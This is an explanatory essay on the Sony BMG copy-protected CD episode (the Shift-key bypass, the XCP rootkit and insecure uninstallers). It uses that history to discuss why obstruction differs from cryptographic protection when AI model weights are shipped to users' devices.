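# Easily bypassed copy protection: the music CD episode and the protection of AI model files

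## What is the difference between obstructing access to a file and securing it?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts what a person can do with a file or disc they possess. DRM can tie a song to one music program, stop a reader from printing a page of an e-book, or keep a French DVD from playing on an American player. Record companies, film studios and software publishers adopted it because copying a digital file costs almost nothing and loses no quality. In the early 2000s record labels extended it to music CDs, and buyers found that they could bypass the protection on many of the discs by holding down one key on a computer keyboard.

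AI developers now have a version of the record labels' problem. An AI model is, for practical purposes, a file, and some developers put that file on devices that other people own. They want those people to be able to use the model but not copy it. Developers can protect the file in two quite different ways. Obstruction makes the file tedious to reach, but the person it is meant to stop still has everything needed to open it. Cryptographic protection holds even if its design is public, because the attacker lacks a secret key. The two are easy to confuse because a curious user who opens the protected file sees gibberish either way.

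### What a model file contains

A model file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Software turns a user's text or picture into numbers, combines them with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into an answer. Training sets the weights and is very expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND in 2024, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

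Most people who use a leading model never have access to its file. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). The developer can log requests, decline some of them and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy running on somebody else's hardware, which is why RAND treated the weights as the most important thing to guard.

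Other models have to be stored on the user's own device, which makes their situation similar to that of the music CD. For example, an app that labels photographs without a network connection needs its model file on the user's phone.

### Keys, and what the enemy may know

Encryption scrambles a file using a mathematical procedure called a cipher, which takes the file and a key as inputs. Anyone who has the key can reverse the scrambling, but without it the file looks like random data.

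A key reduces the number of things that must stay secret. The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow explained this to Microsoft researchers with a short history (Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*). He started with a cipher that has no key and moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Anyone who learns the method can read every message, so the sender has to hide the method, and preferably the messenger too. Radio made it impossible to hide the messages, because anyone with an antenna could pick them up. Captured cipher machines made it hard to hide the method. With a good cipher that uses a key, an enemy who has both the message and the machine still can't read the message without the key.

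Modern encryption keys are commonly 128 binary digits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> different keys. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all.

August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, stated the principle in an 1883 article on military cryptography, at a time when armies wanted to send secrets by telegraph. It was the second of his six requirements for a cipher and now carries his name. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* (Gantmann and Akhawe) reprints a translation in which the system must not demand secrecy and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should count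 as public knowledge.

One reason for Kerckhoffs's principle is that designs leak. Engineers change jobs, soldiers lose equipment, and anyone can buy a product and take it apart. If only the key has to be secret, the owner can replace a leaked key without redesigning the system. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will, and Gantmann and Akhawe think modern readers too often forget it. Another reason is that inventors can miss flaws in their own designs. Doctorow cited a saying he called Schneier's Law, after the security expert Bruce Schneier, that anyone can invent a security system so clever that they can't see how to break it. The remedy is to show the design to other clever people and let them try. A developer may still keep a design private under Kerckhoffs's principle, but should not rely on that privacy for protection.

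### The customer as adversary

Encryption assumes a sender, a receiver and an attacker who is neither. Doctorow's *DRM talk for HP research* (2005) gives the example of a shopper who sends a credit-card number to an online store. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the number, but it does not control what the store does with it afterwards.

DRM has only two parties, because the customer who buys a film is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying it. Studios scrambled DVDs with a cipher called the Content Scramble System. Nobody would buy a disc they could not watch, so every licensed player had to contain a key. The customer therefore had the scrambled film, the cipher and the key at home. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released a program written with some friends that unscrambled the films on an ordinary computer. Doctorow argues that better engineering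 would not have prevented this, because any DRM system has to give its attacker those same three things for paying customers to be able to use what they bought.

He probably overstated how fast such systems fail when he told Microsoft that they break in minutes or days and rarely last months. Two years earlier, four of the company's own engineers had written in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) that existing systems typically lasted months to years. But they added that hardly anyone had wanted what those systems protected, and that the same material was available elsewhere without protection. DVDs did contain something people wanted, and their protection was broken soon after home computers and connections became able to handle video. How long an obstruction lasts therefore depends heavily on how many people want to remove it.

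A designer can try to hide the key better, usually through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program or model so that it still works but is hard to understand or copy. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter and Schrittwieser, 2023) defines the opponent, known as a man-at-the-end attacker, as someone with full control over the system on which the software runs. The survey covered 571 papers on obfuscation and found a clear need for better ways to evaluate it. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) adds that the field's goals are much fuzzier than those of cryptography, which rests on precise mathematical definitions, and that researchers often do not assess resilience, roughly how well a protection stands up to attack. No estimate like the ten-trillion-year figure exists for the obfuscation in ordinary products, and the seller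 usually cannot say whether breaking it would take an attacker an afternoon or a year.

Even a perfectly hidden key would not secure the file. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, and Godwin's *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM* explains that the viewer can capture the unencrypted content at that moment. A phone that runs a model is in much the same position, because its processor needs the unencrypted weights to multiply by them. (Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, is an exception.) Encrypting a model file therefore only obstructs access if the key arrives with it, however good the cipher. A longer key doesn't help, since nobody has to guess it.

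### Who holds the key, and who holds the machine

Protections for a model file fall into three arrangements, depending on who controls the machine and where the key is.

| Arrangement | Whose machine | Where the key is | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction on the user's device | The user's | In software on the same device | Find the key, or the decrypted file, on a machine the attacker already controls |
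| Isolation in a chip | The user's | In a part of the chip built to keep the owner out | Defeat the chip |
| File that never leaves the developer | The developer's | With the developer | Break into the developer's systems, or imitate the model from its answers |

Isolation in a chip is an attempt to put a third party back into the arrangement. The customer owns the device, but a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, holds the key and does the decrypting. Godwin describes an early plan for this, which Intel and Microsoft promoted as "trusted computing", with a separate key for each computer. The design of such a chip can be public, as Kerckhoffs would want. But the attacker still physically has the key, so security depends on how hard it is to extract it from the chip, which is a problem of engineering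 rather than mathematics. Schneier (2000), in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, expected any software version to be broken within weeks but hoped that a hardware version would delay professionals for a few years, which was a guess about the hardware of 2000.

Keeping the file on the developer's servers restores the ordinary situation, in which an outside user has neither the key nor the machine. This alone does not make the file safe. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to attack the weights of a server-run model, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in. Another is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities, which needs no access to the file. The highest level of security is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for AI data centres that could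 plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Still, a developer that keeps the file on its servers can fix a vulnerability, change a key or dismiss an employee. If the file is on a million phones, the developer can send out updates but cannot retrieve a copy that somebody has already taken.

### Why one success is enough

A lock that defeats 99,999 people out of every 100,000 sounds like a strong one. Suppose a developer ships a model file on 1,000,000 devices, and suppose each holder independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting the file and posting it online. (Extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model from a device or service whose makers meant to withhold it.) The expected number of successes is

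1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

The chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about e<sup>−10</sup>, which is about 0.000045. The chance of at least one posted copy is therefore about 99.995%.

A much stronger lock can still leave a large risk. If the developer makes extraction ten times harder, the expected number of successful extractions falls to one, and the chance of at least one is still about 63%. Making it a hundred times harder lowers that chance to 9.5%. Lowering it to about 1% requires odds of 1 in 100 million for each holder, a thousandfold improvement on a lock that already stopped nearly everyone. Shipping to fewer people works just as well: with the original lock and only 1,000 holders, the chance is also about 1%.

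The near-certainty in the first calculation depends on assuming that holders' chances are independent, but they are not, because real devices share a design. Suppose the design is equally likely to have no usable flaw or to have one that gives each holder a 2 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one is now only about 50%. Communication between holders has the opposite effect, because once one of them explains how it worked, everyone else's odds jump. The 99.995% figure therefore illustrates scale and is not a forecast for any particular product.

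One successful bypass matters this much because copies are free. Halderman and Felten (2006) observed in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that if a single user puts an unprotected copy of the music on a file-sharing network, the whole world can have it. Biddle and colleagues spelled out the assumptions behind that claim: some fraction of users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, people will copy it if that is possible and interesting, and fast connections link them together. This also answers much of the argument that DRM only has to slow down ordinary people, like a speed bump. Doctorow replied that ordinary people don't have to break anything, because they can just search for the copy that a cleverer person has already made.

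People can spread a method for bypassing the protection as well as copies of the file. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if it was "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what an attacker learns on one device opens all the others. Giving each device its own key guards against the spread of a stolen key, but not against the spread of an unlocked copy that someone has posted.

This argument applies to some AI models better than others. The assumption about interest is the weakest, since very few people may want to copy a model that sorts holiday photographs. RAND noted that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, but a file that fits on a phone lacks that protection. Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets because those are not widely distributed. The same exclusion covers a model that stays on its developer's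 servers, where there are only a few well-guarded copies.

### Four attackers

Whether a protection is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Four kinds of attacker cover most cases. For three of them, RAND's classes of cyber operation give a rough scale of the people, time and money involved. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these classes.

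The casual user wants a copy and has no special skill. Schneier thought almost any countermeasure works against this person until somebody publishes a tool for bypassing it.

A skilled hobbyist can analyse a program and switch off its security code, and may enjoy the challenge more than getting the file. Such a person fits RAND's two lowest classes of attacker. The lowest is one person working for several days with up to $1,000, and the next is a more capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000.

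The criminal group wants profit. RAND assumes it has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The same class includes disgruntled employees, who have far less money but are already inside the building.

Of all attackers, states have the most people, time and money. A standard operation by a leading cyber power is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and RAND thought the top nations could each run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

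RAND defined these classes for attacks on an organisation, where outsiders start with no access. An attacker who has bought the phone that stores a model file starts with physical access, so the same budget achieves much more.

AI is also narrowing the gap between the casual user and the skilled hobbyist. Lawfare described an investigation by the security firm OALABS Research into a single hacker who used two AI models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He was not an expert. He even edited his own résumé, with his full name on it, on the hacked server he was using to launch the attacks. Developers have since released stronger models than those two.

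## How did copy-protected music CDs work, and why did one key press defeat them?

The songs on a music CD were not encrypted, unlike films on DVD. Sony and Philips designed the CD in the late 1970s to replace vinyl records, and every player since then was built to play unencrypted audio. *CD Copy Protection*, a 2005 post by the computer scientist Edward Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that ordinary players could not read encrypted music, so most customers would have no use for an encrypted disc.

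A label therefore had to sell a disc that any CD player could read, while stopping computers from reading the same tracks. The tracks were not encrypted, so the label could only put obstacles in the way of the copying program. Companies sold two kinds. Passive protection altered the layout of the disc so that computers would misread it. Active protection put software on the buyer's computer that interfered with copying.

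### Passive protection

Every CD has a table of contents, which lists where each track starts and whether it contains audio or data. A disc can have several sessions, each with its own table, so that people can add files to recordable discs later. An ordinary CD player reads only the first session's table, while a computer's drive starts with the last one and works backwards. A record label could put a correct table in the first session and a false one in the second, and only computers would misread the disc.

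*Evaluating New Copy-Prevention Techniques for Audio CDs* describes Halderman's tests of three such discs at Princeton in 2002. The soundtrack album *More Music from The Fast and the Furious* had a false table in which the songs started four seconds apart. Celine Dion's *A New Day Has Come* appeared to end in a half-finished recording session. One drive rejected this disc and then could not read any other until Halderman restarted the computer. The table on a Charley Pride album listed every song as data. Most CD players ignored this label because they check a track's type in the track itself.

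These discs were quite hard to copy. Halderman tried 75 combinations of disc, drive and program, and only 13 clearly worked. All 13 involved one of two specialist copying programs, and the Windows programs that most people used failed every time. But he found nearly every track from the discs when he searched the file-sharing networks Kazaa and Gnutella in May 2002.

That same month, people were sharing a much cheaper method on internet newsgroups. The false table was near the outer edge of the disc, so covering the edge with a felt-tip marker left the drive able to read only the correct table. Reuters tried this on the Celine Dion album, and according to CBS News' *Copy-Proof CDs Cheaply Cracked*, the disc then played and copied without trouble on a PC that previously couldn't play it. Sony had shipped more than 11 million protected discs in Europe since the previous autumn.

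Even without the marker, passive protection would not have lasted long, because it depended on faults in other companies' products. Manufacturers had reason to fix those faults, since a drive that can handle a strangely laid out disc also handles scratched discs better. Halderman read the source code of one program that had failed and traced the errors to a handful of procedures. Users could download a corrected program, but the label could not change discs it had already sold. The label also could not simply make later discs stranger, because some DVD players, games consoles and car stereos already rejected the existing ones. In early 2006, Felten and Halderman wrote in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that they knew of no CD on sale that still relied on passive protection alone.

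### Active protection

Active protection lets the computer read the songs but spoils the sound. Sony BMG used two such systems, MediaMax from the American company SunnComm and XCP from the British company First4Internet. Each installed a driver, software that sits between the CD drive and the programs that use it. When the driver recognised a protected disc, it let the disc's own music player read the songs normally and corrupted the sound for every other program. Halderman and Felten found that MediaMax added random jitter, which made the album seem badly scratched, while XCP replaced the music with noise.

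The driver could do this only if it was running, and buyers had no reason to install it, since it gave them nothing and stopped them from using the programs they liked. Both companies solved this problem with autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program from a disc as soon as someone inserts it. Software makers mostly used autorun to show a welcome screen or a menu, but it would run any program the disc specified.

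Autorun left a short gap, because the installer was supposed to wait until the buyer accepted a licence agreement. A buyer could ignore the agreement and copy the disc in the meantime. XCP's installer dealt with this by checking the computer for nearly 200 known copying programs. If it found one running, it gave the user 30 seconds to close it and then ejected the disc. A copying program that was not on the list, or that the user had renamed, escaped the check. MediaMax simply started its driver before showing the agreement. (XCP also concealed itself with a rootkit, software that hides files or programs from a computer's owner and its security tools.)

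### The digital copy

Buyers had complained loudly about CDs they could not use on a computer, so the labels offered a digital copy of the album as a substitute, in the form of computer files protected by DRM. Some discs already contained these files, in Microsoft's Windows Media format. On Sony BMG's later discs, the supplied player made them from the CD tracks.

The digital copy allowed more than earlier protected discs had. According to SunnComm's documents and press reports, buyers of a 2003 MediaMax disc could keep the songs on their hard drive, play them without the disc, and burn them to CDs up to three times. They could also transfer songs to portable players that supported Microsoft's DRM, and email friends links to copies that expired after ten days. But each file was licensed to one PC and would not play on another.

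These rules followed the labels' business plans more closely than the law. Halderman and Felten pointed out that the software let a buyer burn three copies for friends, which copyright could forbid, but stopped the buyer from moving the songs to an iPod, which was legal.

The limit on burned copies was also weak. The player did not contact a server, so it had to keep the count on the buyer's own computer. After burning copies, a buyer could undo the change to the count by restoring the computer to its earlier state. XCP scrambled its count with a random key, but the method was so simple that someone who knew the current count could change it to any other number without learning the key.

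### Holding down Shift

In September 2003 BMG, which merged with Sony's record business in 2004, released an Anthony Hamilton album in the United States with a new version of MediaMax, CD3. SunnComm had quoted outside testers who found "an incredible level of security for the music". Halderman bought the album from Amazon and tested that claim in *Analysis of the MediaMax CD3 Copy-Prevention System* (2003).

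With the driver running, common programs produced badly garbled copies. The same programs copied every track perfectly once the driver was stopped, so the tracks had no other protection. The driver normally reached the computer through autorun, which Windows skips if the user holds down the Shift key while inserting the disc. A buyer who held Shift for a few seconds could therefore copy the disc like an ordinary music CD.

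Holding down Shift did not help if the driver was already running, either because the buyer had accepted the licence agreement or because the disc's software had run since the computer last started. In either case, the buyer had to switch the driver off before copying the disc. Halderman thought a moderately skilled programmer could write a tool to do that in a few minutes.

Many people did not need to press the key. Computers running Linux or the older Mac OS 9 could not run the software, and some Windows users had already turned autorun off, as security experts advised. Halderman thought many buyers would copy the disc without noticing it was protected. He noted that the testers' results may still have been accurate if they always started SunnComm's software before trying to copy.

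Four days after the album went on sale, Halderman found all its songs on Kazaa. This is limited evidence that the copy protection failed, because stopping file sharing may not have been its purpose. He and Felten later wrote that record executives probably knew DRM could not stop file sharing, and that the systems they studied looked designed to slow down copying between friends. Even this more modest aim required stopping people with no technical skill, so it was a serious problem that anyone could bypass the protection by holding down the Shift key.

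SunnComm threatened to sue Halderman and then backed down. Its chief executive, Peter Jacobs, argued that the protection was still useful because people who had to hold down a key would know they were doing something unauthorised, which would deter many of them. He may have been right about some buyers, but on that view the driver was little more than a notice against copying the disc.

The weakness was hard to fix because the protection software could not block the bypass if it never started. SunnComm announced in February 2005 that an updated MediaMax blocked the Shift method. The Register's *SunnComm fixes 'Shift Key' embarrassment* reported that the company believed average consumers would not bother to break the new version, and that it was not worried about researchers. Techdirt's *SunnComm Negates The Shift Key Attack* noted that the company had not made clear how the fix worked.

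None of the discs that the Princeton researchers examined had the fix. In November 2005, Princeton CITP's *What Does MediaMax Accomplish?* listed holding Shift among the ways to defeat MediaMax. A reader objected that SunnComm had solved the problem months earlier, and Felten replied that he had tried the key on a version 5 disc and it worked. The reader then suggested that the researchers might have had older software. That is possible for one of the three version 5 albums in their 2006 paper, since that album came out in 2004, but the other two came out in 2005. The paper again reported that holding Shift kept the protection from loading. A working fix may have existed on some other disc, but if so, SunnComm's customers did not use it consistently.

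### Burning and re-ripping

Holding Shift let a buyer ignore the digital copy and take the songs straight from the CD tracks. A separate workaround, which Sony BMG itself explained to customers, removed the restrictions from the digital copy.

The company did this because of the iPod, by far the most popular portable player. The iPod could not play files with Microsoft's DRM, and Apple would not license its own FairPlay DRM for use on protected CDs. The iPod could play ordinary MP3 files, but Sony BMG did not want to supply the songs without protection. According to Phoenix New Times, customers who complained were advised to write to Apple and demand a change, or to burn the restricted files to a blank CD and then rip that CD into Apple's iTunes.

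This worked because a burned music CD, like the original disc, has to play in ordinary CD players, so its songs must be unencrypted. The supplied player could burn copies of whole albums that included the protection software and did not permit further copying. But Microsoft's own player could also burn the Windows Media files, and it produced a plain CD. Whenever a DRM system lets its files pass into another system, their protection depends on that second system, which in this case was the unprotected CD.

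Musicians, including the Dave Matthews Band, Foo Fighters and Switchfoot, gave their fans the same advice, according to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald in the autumn of 2005. Switchfoot's guitarist also used a fan site hosted by Sony to post a link to a program that bypassed the protection on the band's own album. Artists' managers complained that security so easy to beat, in Sony BMG's case with the company's help, made a mockery of the whole idea. EMI, which was testing its own protected discs, would not tell customers how to get round them. By then Sony BMG had sold more than 13 million protected discs.

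Its instructions made sense if the aim was to keep iPod owners as customers, but they defeated the copy protection because they left the buyer with the unrestricted files that the disc was supposed to prevent.

### A secret mark in the music

MediaMax's driver had to leave other CDs alone, so it needed a way to recognise the discs it protected. SunnComm put a watermark in the music, an inaudible change to the sound lasting 0.4 seconds, about five seconds into each track. When someone inserted a disc, the driver read a tiny sample from that place and blocked copying if it found the watermark.

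Halderman and Felten thought such a mark should appear only on protected discs, be quick to find, and be hard to remove or forge. Forgery mattered because a label that could forge the mark could protect its own discs with the software SunnComm had already put on people's computers, without paying SunnComm.

SunnComm relied on the complexity and secrecy of its design to prevent forgery, but Halderman and Felten worked the design out. They recorded the driver's requests to the CD drive, which showed which parts of each track it read. They then compared three releases of the Velvet Revolver album *Contraband*. The Japanese release had no protection and the European one had another company's passive protection, but the audio on both was identical. The American release, with MediaMax, differed slightly in a few places, and those differences contained the mark. They worked out the remaining details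 by repeatedly making their own marked discs and checking whether SunnComm's driver recognised them.

They concluded that SunnComm's secrecy had "proved tedious rather than impossible to defeat". The work took skill and patience, but the company had supplied everything they needed by selling the marked music in shops and shipping a program that anyone could use to check a guess. A forger did not need the full design, only enough to locate the mark and copy the faintest part of the sound from a protected track to an unprotected one. Removing the mark was even easier, because converting a song to MP3 and burning it back to a CD destroyed the mark.

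Halderman and Felten suggested a digital signature, which could have prevented the forgery. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. SunnComm would have kept the secret key at its offices and put only the public key on its discs. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, the researchers could then have learned everything else about the scheme without being able to forge a mark. This could have stopped labels from using SunnComm's technology without paying. It would not have stopped customers from removing the mark, because any change to the music that wiped out the old mark could wipe out the signature too.

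### Did the added complexity help?

Halderman and Felten claimed in 2006 that the newer CD systems resisted attack no better than the simpler early ones, and that greater complexity might even have made matters worse. How the systems responded when a Windows user held down Shift mostly supports these claims, with one exception.

| System | What kept copying programs from the songs | Effect of holding Shift |
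|---|---|---|
| The three discs tested in 2002 | Errors in the table of contents | None, because the protection did not depend on software |
| MediaMax CD3 (2003) | A driver | Any program could copy the songs |
| MediaMax version 5 (2004–05) | An updated driver | Any program could copy the songs |
| XCP (2005) | A driver and an extra data track | The driver did not load, but most popular programs still could not see the songs |

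MediaMax was far more elaborate than the protection on the 2002 discs, with a driver, a watermark, a music player and a licensing system. Yet the 2002 discs had resisted every popular Windows program in Halderman's tests, while one key press defeated MediaMax. SunnComm had promised labels that its discs would play on every player, so it had to leave the CD tracks in their standard form. In effect, it accepted weaker protection against copying in return for fewer complaints.

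XCP is the exception, because holding Shift was not enough to defeat it. Felten and Halderman had written in their earlier article that the Shift key alone defeated both systems, but their longer paper describes a further obstacle. An XCP disc had an extra data track in its second session, which made Windows treat the whole disc as data and hid the songs from Windows Media Player, iTunes and most other popular programs. Holding Shift kept the driver off the computer but did not make the songs visible to these programs. The buyer also needed a more advanced copying program, a Mac or Linux computer, or the felt-tip marker.

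So XCP did resist casual copying somewhat better than MediaMax, but this extra resistance came from the simplest part of the system. Halderman and Felten could make discs with the same layout using ordinary burning equipment. It was also likely to weaken with time, as passive protection had before. The copying program Nero failed with all three discs in 2002, but the 2006 paper lists it among the programs that could read XCP discs. (The layouts were not the same, so this isn't a strict comparison.)

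A second obstacle adds protection if the buyer has to get past both, as with XCP's driver and extra track. Most of the added complexity instead gave the buyer more ways to reach the same songs, and any one of them was enough. A buyer who could not stop the driver from loading could try to remove the watermark, switch off the driver, or get the music out through the supplied player.

Halderman and Felten based their claim on a list of attacks that worked. They did not repeat the 75 trials of 2002 on the newer discs, or count how many ordinary buyers tried to copy an album and gave up. Their evidence is strong on what an informed user could do but much weaker on the uninformed majority. Sony BMG presumably had that majority in mind, because CDRinfo's *Sony BMG hinders music pirates with protected CD* described the company's technology as a "speed bump" and added that Mac users faced no restrictions.

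### The end of the digital copy on CD

In 2003 Halderman predicted that record companies would eventually abandon copy-protected CDs and put their effort into online services such as Apple's iTunes store. Sony BMG's copy protection ended quickly, more because of the software hidden on its discs than because of the Shift key. In late December 2005, lawyers announced a preliminary settlement of the main class actions, under which the company would stop shipping discs with XCP or MediaMax. EMI dropped its own system in 2006. The music industry has since stopped putting separate digital copies on CDs, although a new vinyl record may come with a code for downloading the album.

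## Why did Sony BMG's discs hide software on buyers' computers, and what did it cost?

Sony BMG's copy protection worked only while its driver was running, and the owner of a computer can normally find a driver and delete it. Felten and Halderman argued that the designers therefore had to get software onto the computers of people who did not want it, and then keep those people from removing it. Makers of spyware, which secretly monitors a computer's user, face the same problems, and Sony BMG's two suppliers used much the same methods. They misled buyers about what was being installed or installed it without asking, provided no uninstaller, and hid the software.

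Felten and Halderman thought the cause lay in the task of protecting CDs rather than in one supplier's carelessness, because XCP and MediaMax came from rival companies and were two of the three main systems.

Sony BMG shipped XCP on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on 37 titles and more than 20 million discs, according to a class-action complaint cited by Halderman and Felten. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) gives a lower combined figure of 12.6 million, but it covers only discs made between January and November 2005. MediaMax had been on sale since 2003, which may explain much of the gap. Customers had bought about 2.1 million of the XCP discs, according to media reports cited in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006). Nobody knows how many of those customers played the discs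 on a Windows computer.

### What the rootkit hid

Programs find out what is on a computer by requesting lists from Windows. Alongside its driver, XCP installed a rootkit that intercepted these lists and removed every file, running program and Windows setting whose name began with a certain short string of characters. First4Internet had given such names to most of XCP's own parts, including the driver and the count of burned copies, so even the computer's administrator could not see them.

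The rootkit hid any program whose name began with the right characters, no matter who had written it. A researcher at F-Secure, a Finnish security company, demonstrated this to MIT Technology Review by renaming the Windows calculator and starting it. The calculator did not appear in the list of running programs. By the end of 2005, at least two Trojan horses, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones, had used XCP's rootkit to hide themselves. One arrived by email and let an attacker control the computer through a chat network.

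How much the rootkit helped such attackers is debatable. Mark Russinovich, the Windows expert who exposed it, thought the press made too much of the Trojans, because a malicious program could have included its own rootkit. He was more concerned that people cannot manage software they cannot see. Halderman and Felten pointed out that a program without administrator rights could not normally hide from administrators, but XCP's rootkit made this possible. The email Trojan did not spread far.

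The software also caused trouble when no attacker was involved. In the summer of 2005 John Guarino, who repaired computers in Manhattan, kept finding the same strange files on his customers' machines. When he deleted them, the CD drives stopped working, because XCP had hooked into the software that ran the drives. He usually had to reinstall Windows.

### Installing before the buyer agreed

MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed software whether or not the buyer accepted the licence agreement. Version 5 copied almost twelve megabytes of files to the hard disk before showing the agreement. If the buyer declined, the files stayed and a driver kept running until the computer shut down. If that buyer later inserted a MediaMax disc again, the driver could start running every time the computer started.

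Halderman and Felten suggested two explanations for that last behaviour. SunnComm might not have tested what happened when a buyer declined and came back, or it might have known and approved. They had no doubt that the company had deliberately installed software without consent in the first place.

People who had declined the agreement assumed that MediaMax was not on their computers, which made its security flaws worse. Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of the security firm iSEC Partners found that any user of a shared computer could alter MediaMax's program files. Someone with a restricted account could plant malicious code in them, and the code would run when the next person played a MediaMax disc, probably with almost complete control of the machine. Sony BMG released a patch, but Halderman and Felten found that installing it could also run the planted code.

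XCP waited for the buyer to accept an agreement before installing itself fully, but the agreement mentioned only "a small proprietary software program" to protect the music on that disc. Felten and Halderman thought this wording could hardly cover a rootkit, or software that restricted every other XCP disc the buyer owned.

### Reports on listening

Both systems also reported what people played. When a buyer inserted a protected disc, the supplied music player contacted a website (Sony's for XCP, SunnComm's for MediaMax) to fetch pictures or advertisements. Its request included a code for the album, so the server could record the album, the time and the computer's internet address. The licence agreement stated that the software would not collect personal information.

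First4Internet replied that the communication was one-way because the player only retrieved a banner. Russinovich rejected this defence in *Premature Victory Declaration?* and earlier posts on the same blog. An ordinary web server logs every request, so Sony could see which computer had played which disc, although he doubted that it was using the information. He also noted that Sony BMG could have used the same connection to tell affected customers about its recall, but had not done so nearly two weeks after announcing it.

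### Uninstallers that made things worse

Neither system came with an uninstaller. A customer who wanted to remove XCP had to fill out an online form, wait for an email, fill out a second form, install more software and wait for another email with a link. The link expired after a week and worked only on the computer used to make the request. Russinovich wrote that he had analysed virulent spyware that was easier to remove.

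As complaints mounted, both suppliers offered uninstallers through web pages. Each uninstaller installed a small component that downloaded the removal program from whatever address a web page supplied and ran it. The component did not check whether the address or the program was genuine, and it stayed on the computer after the uninstaller finished. Any malicious website the customer later visited could therefore use it to run its own code.

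Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student, first noticed the danger in XCP's component. Halderman and Felten then built a harmless demonstration web page that installed and ran their own program. They called the uninstaller a far greater risk than the rootkit.

An ordinary downloadable uninstaller would have avoided the problem, as would checking a digital signature before running anything. Halderman and Felten suspected that the companies chose the riskier method so they could change or withdraw the uninstaller later.

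### The label and its suppliers

That suspicion came from their explanation of the episode, that the suppliers' interests differed from Sony BMG's. Sony BMG was the world's second-largest record company and had a valuable name to lose. SunnComm and First4Internet were start-ups with few assets that might fail anyway, so one more risk mattered less to them.

A supplier also gained from every installation in a way that the label did not. Once MediaMax was on a computer, it could restrict MediaMax discs from any label, so more installations made the system more attractive to SunnComm's next customer. This gave SunnComm a reason to install its software on the computers of people who had refused it, and to make it hard to remove. A label that fully understood the software could have insisted on something safer, but Halderman and Felten thought Sony BMG probably did not understand it well enough.

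Sony BMG had reasons to check the two companies that supplied its copy-protection software. According to *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007), First4Internet had mostly worked on filtering pornographic images. SunnComm had started out supplying Elvis impersonators, and it bought a floppy-disk factory in 2001.

But Mulligan and Perzanowski doubted that ignorance was the main explanation. One of Sony BMG's parent companies had plenty of technical experts, and music companies commonly hired outsiders to review new DRM. They thought the company had more likely taken a calculated risk. Customers who understood the discs would not have paid full price for them, so the company could either lower the price or obscure what it was selling.

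But every major label faced the same choice, and most of Sony BMG's competitors used less intrusive protection. Mulligan and Perzanowski suggested that Sony's habit of guarding its products aggressively might explain the difference. For example, Sony had demanded that a hobbyist withdraw software that made its robot dog dance.

The companies disagreed about who was responsible. In July 2007 Sony BMG sued SunnComm's successor for negligence and breach of contract, and the successor replied that Sony BMG had kept "final authority" over what MediaMax did. The difference in incentives explains quite well why the suppliers built such software, but less well why Sony BMG kept selling XCP discs after a security company had warned it about the rootkit.

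### Legal threats and delayed disclosure

Researchers who examined these discs also had to worry about being sued. On 9 October 2003, days after Halderman published the Shift-key bypass, SunnComm announced it would take legal action against him. Its share price had dropped sharply, according to an email in *more on Update on Shift Key Breking CD Copy Protection Technology* (Farber, 2003).

The threat was based on anti-circumvention law, which forbids bypassing technical protection on copyrighted works. The American version, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, also forbids trafficking in tools that bypass it. Gelman explained in *No Legal Action Against Shift-key Bypass Discoverer* that SunnComm was treating the publication of a research paper as trafficking.

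SunnComm backed down the next day. In its press release, preserved in a mailing-list message by Hartman (2003), *reversal press release*, the company still called Halderman's report inaccurate but said that suing university researchers might have a "chilling effect" on research. Gelman said SunnComm reversed course for a more practical reason, because BMG, whose disc Halderman had tested, did not want a lawsuit.

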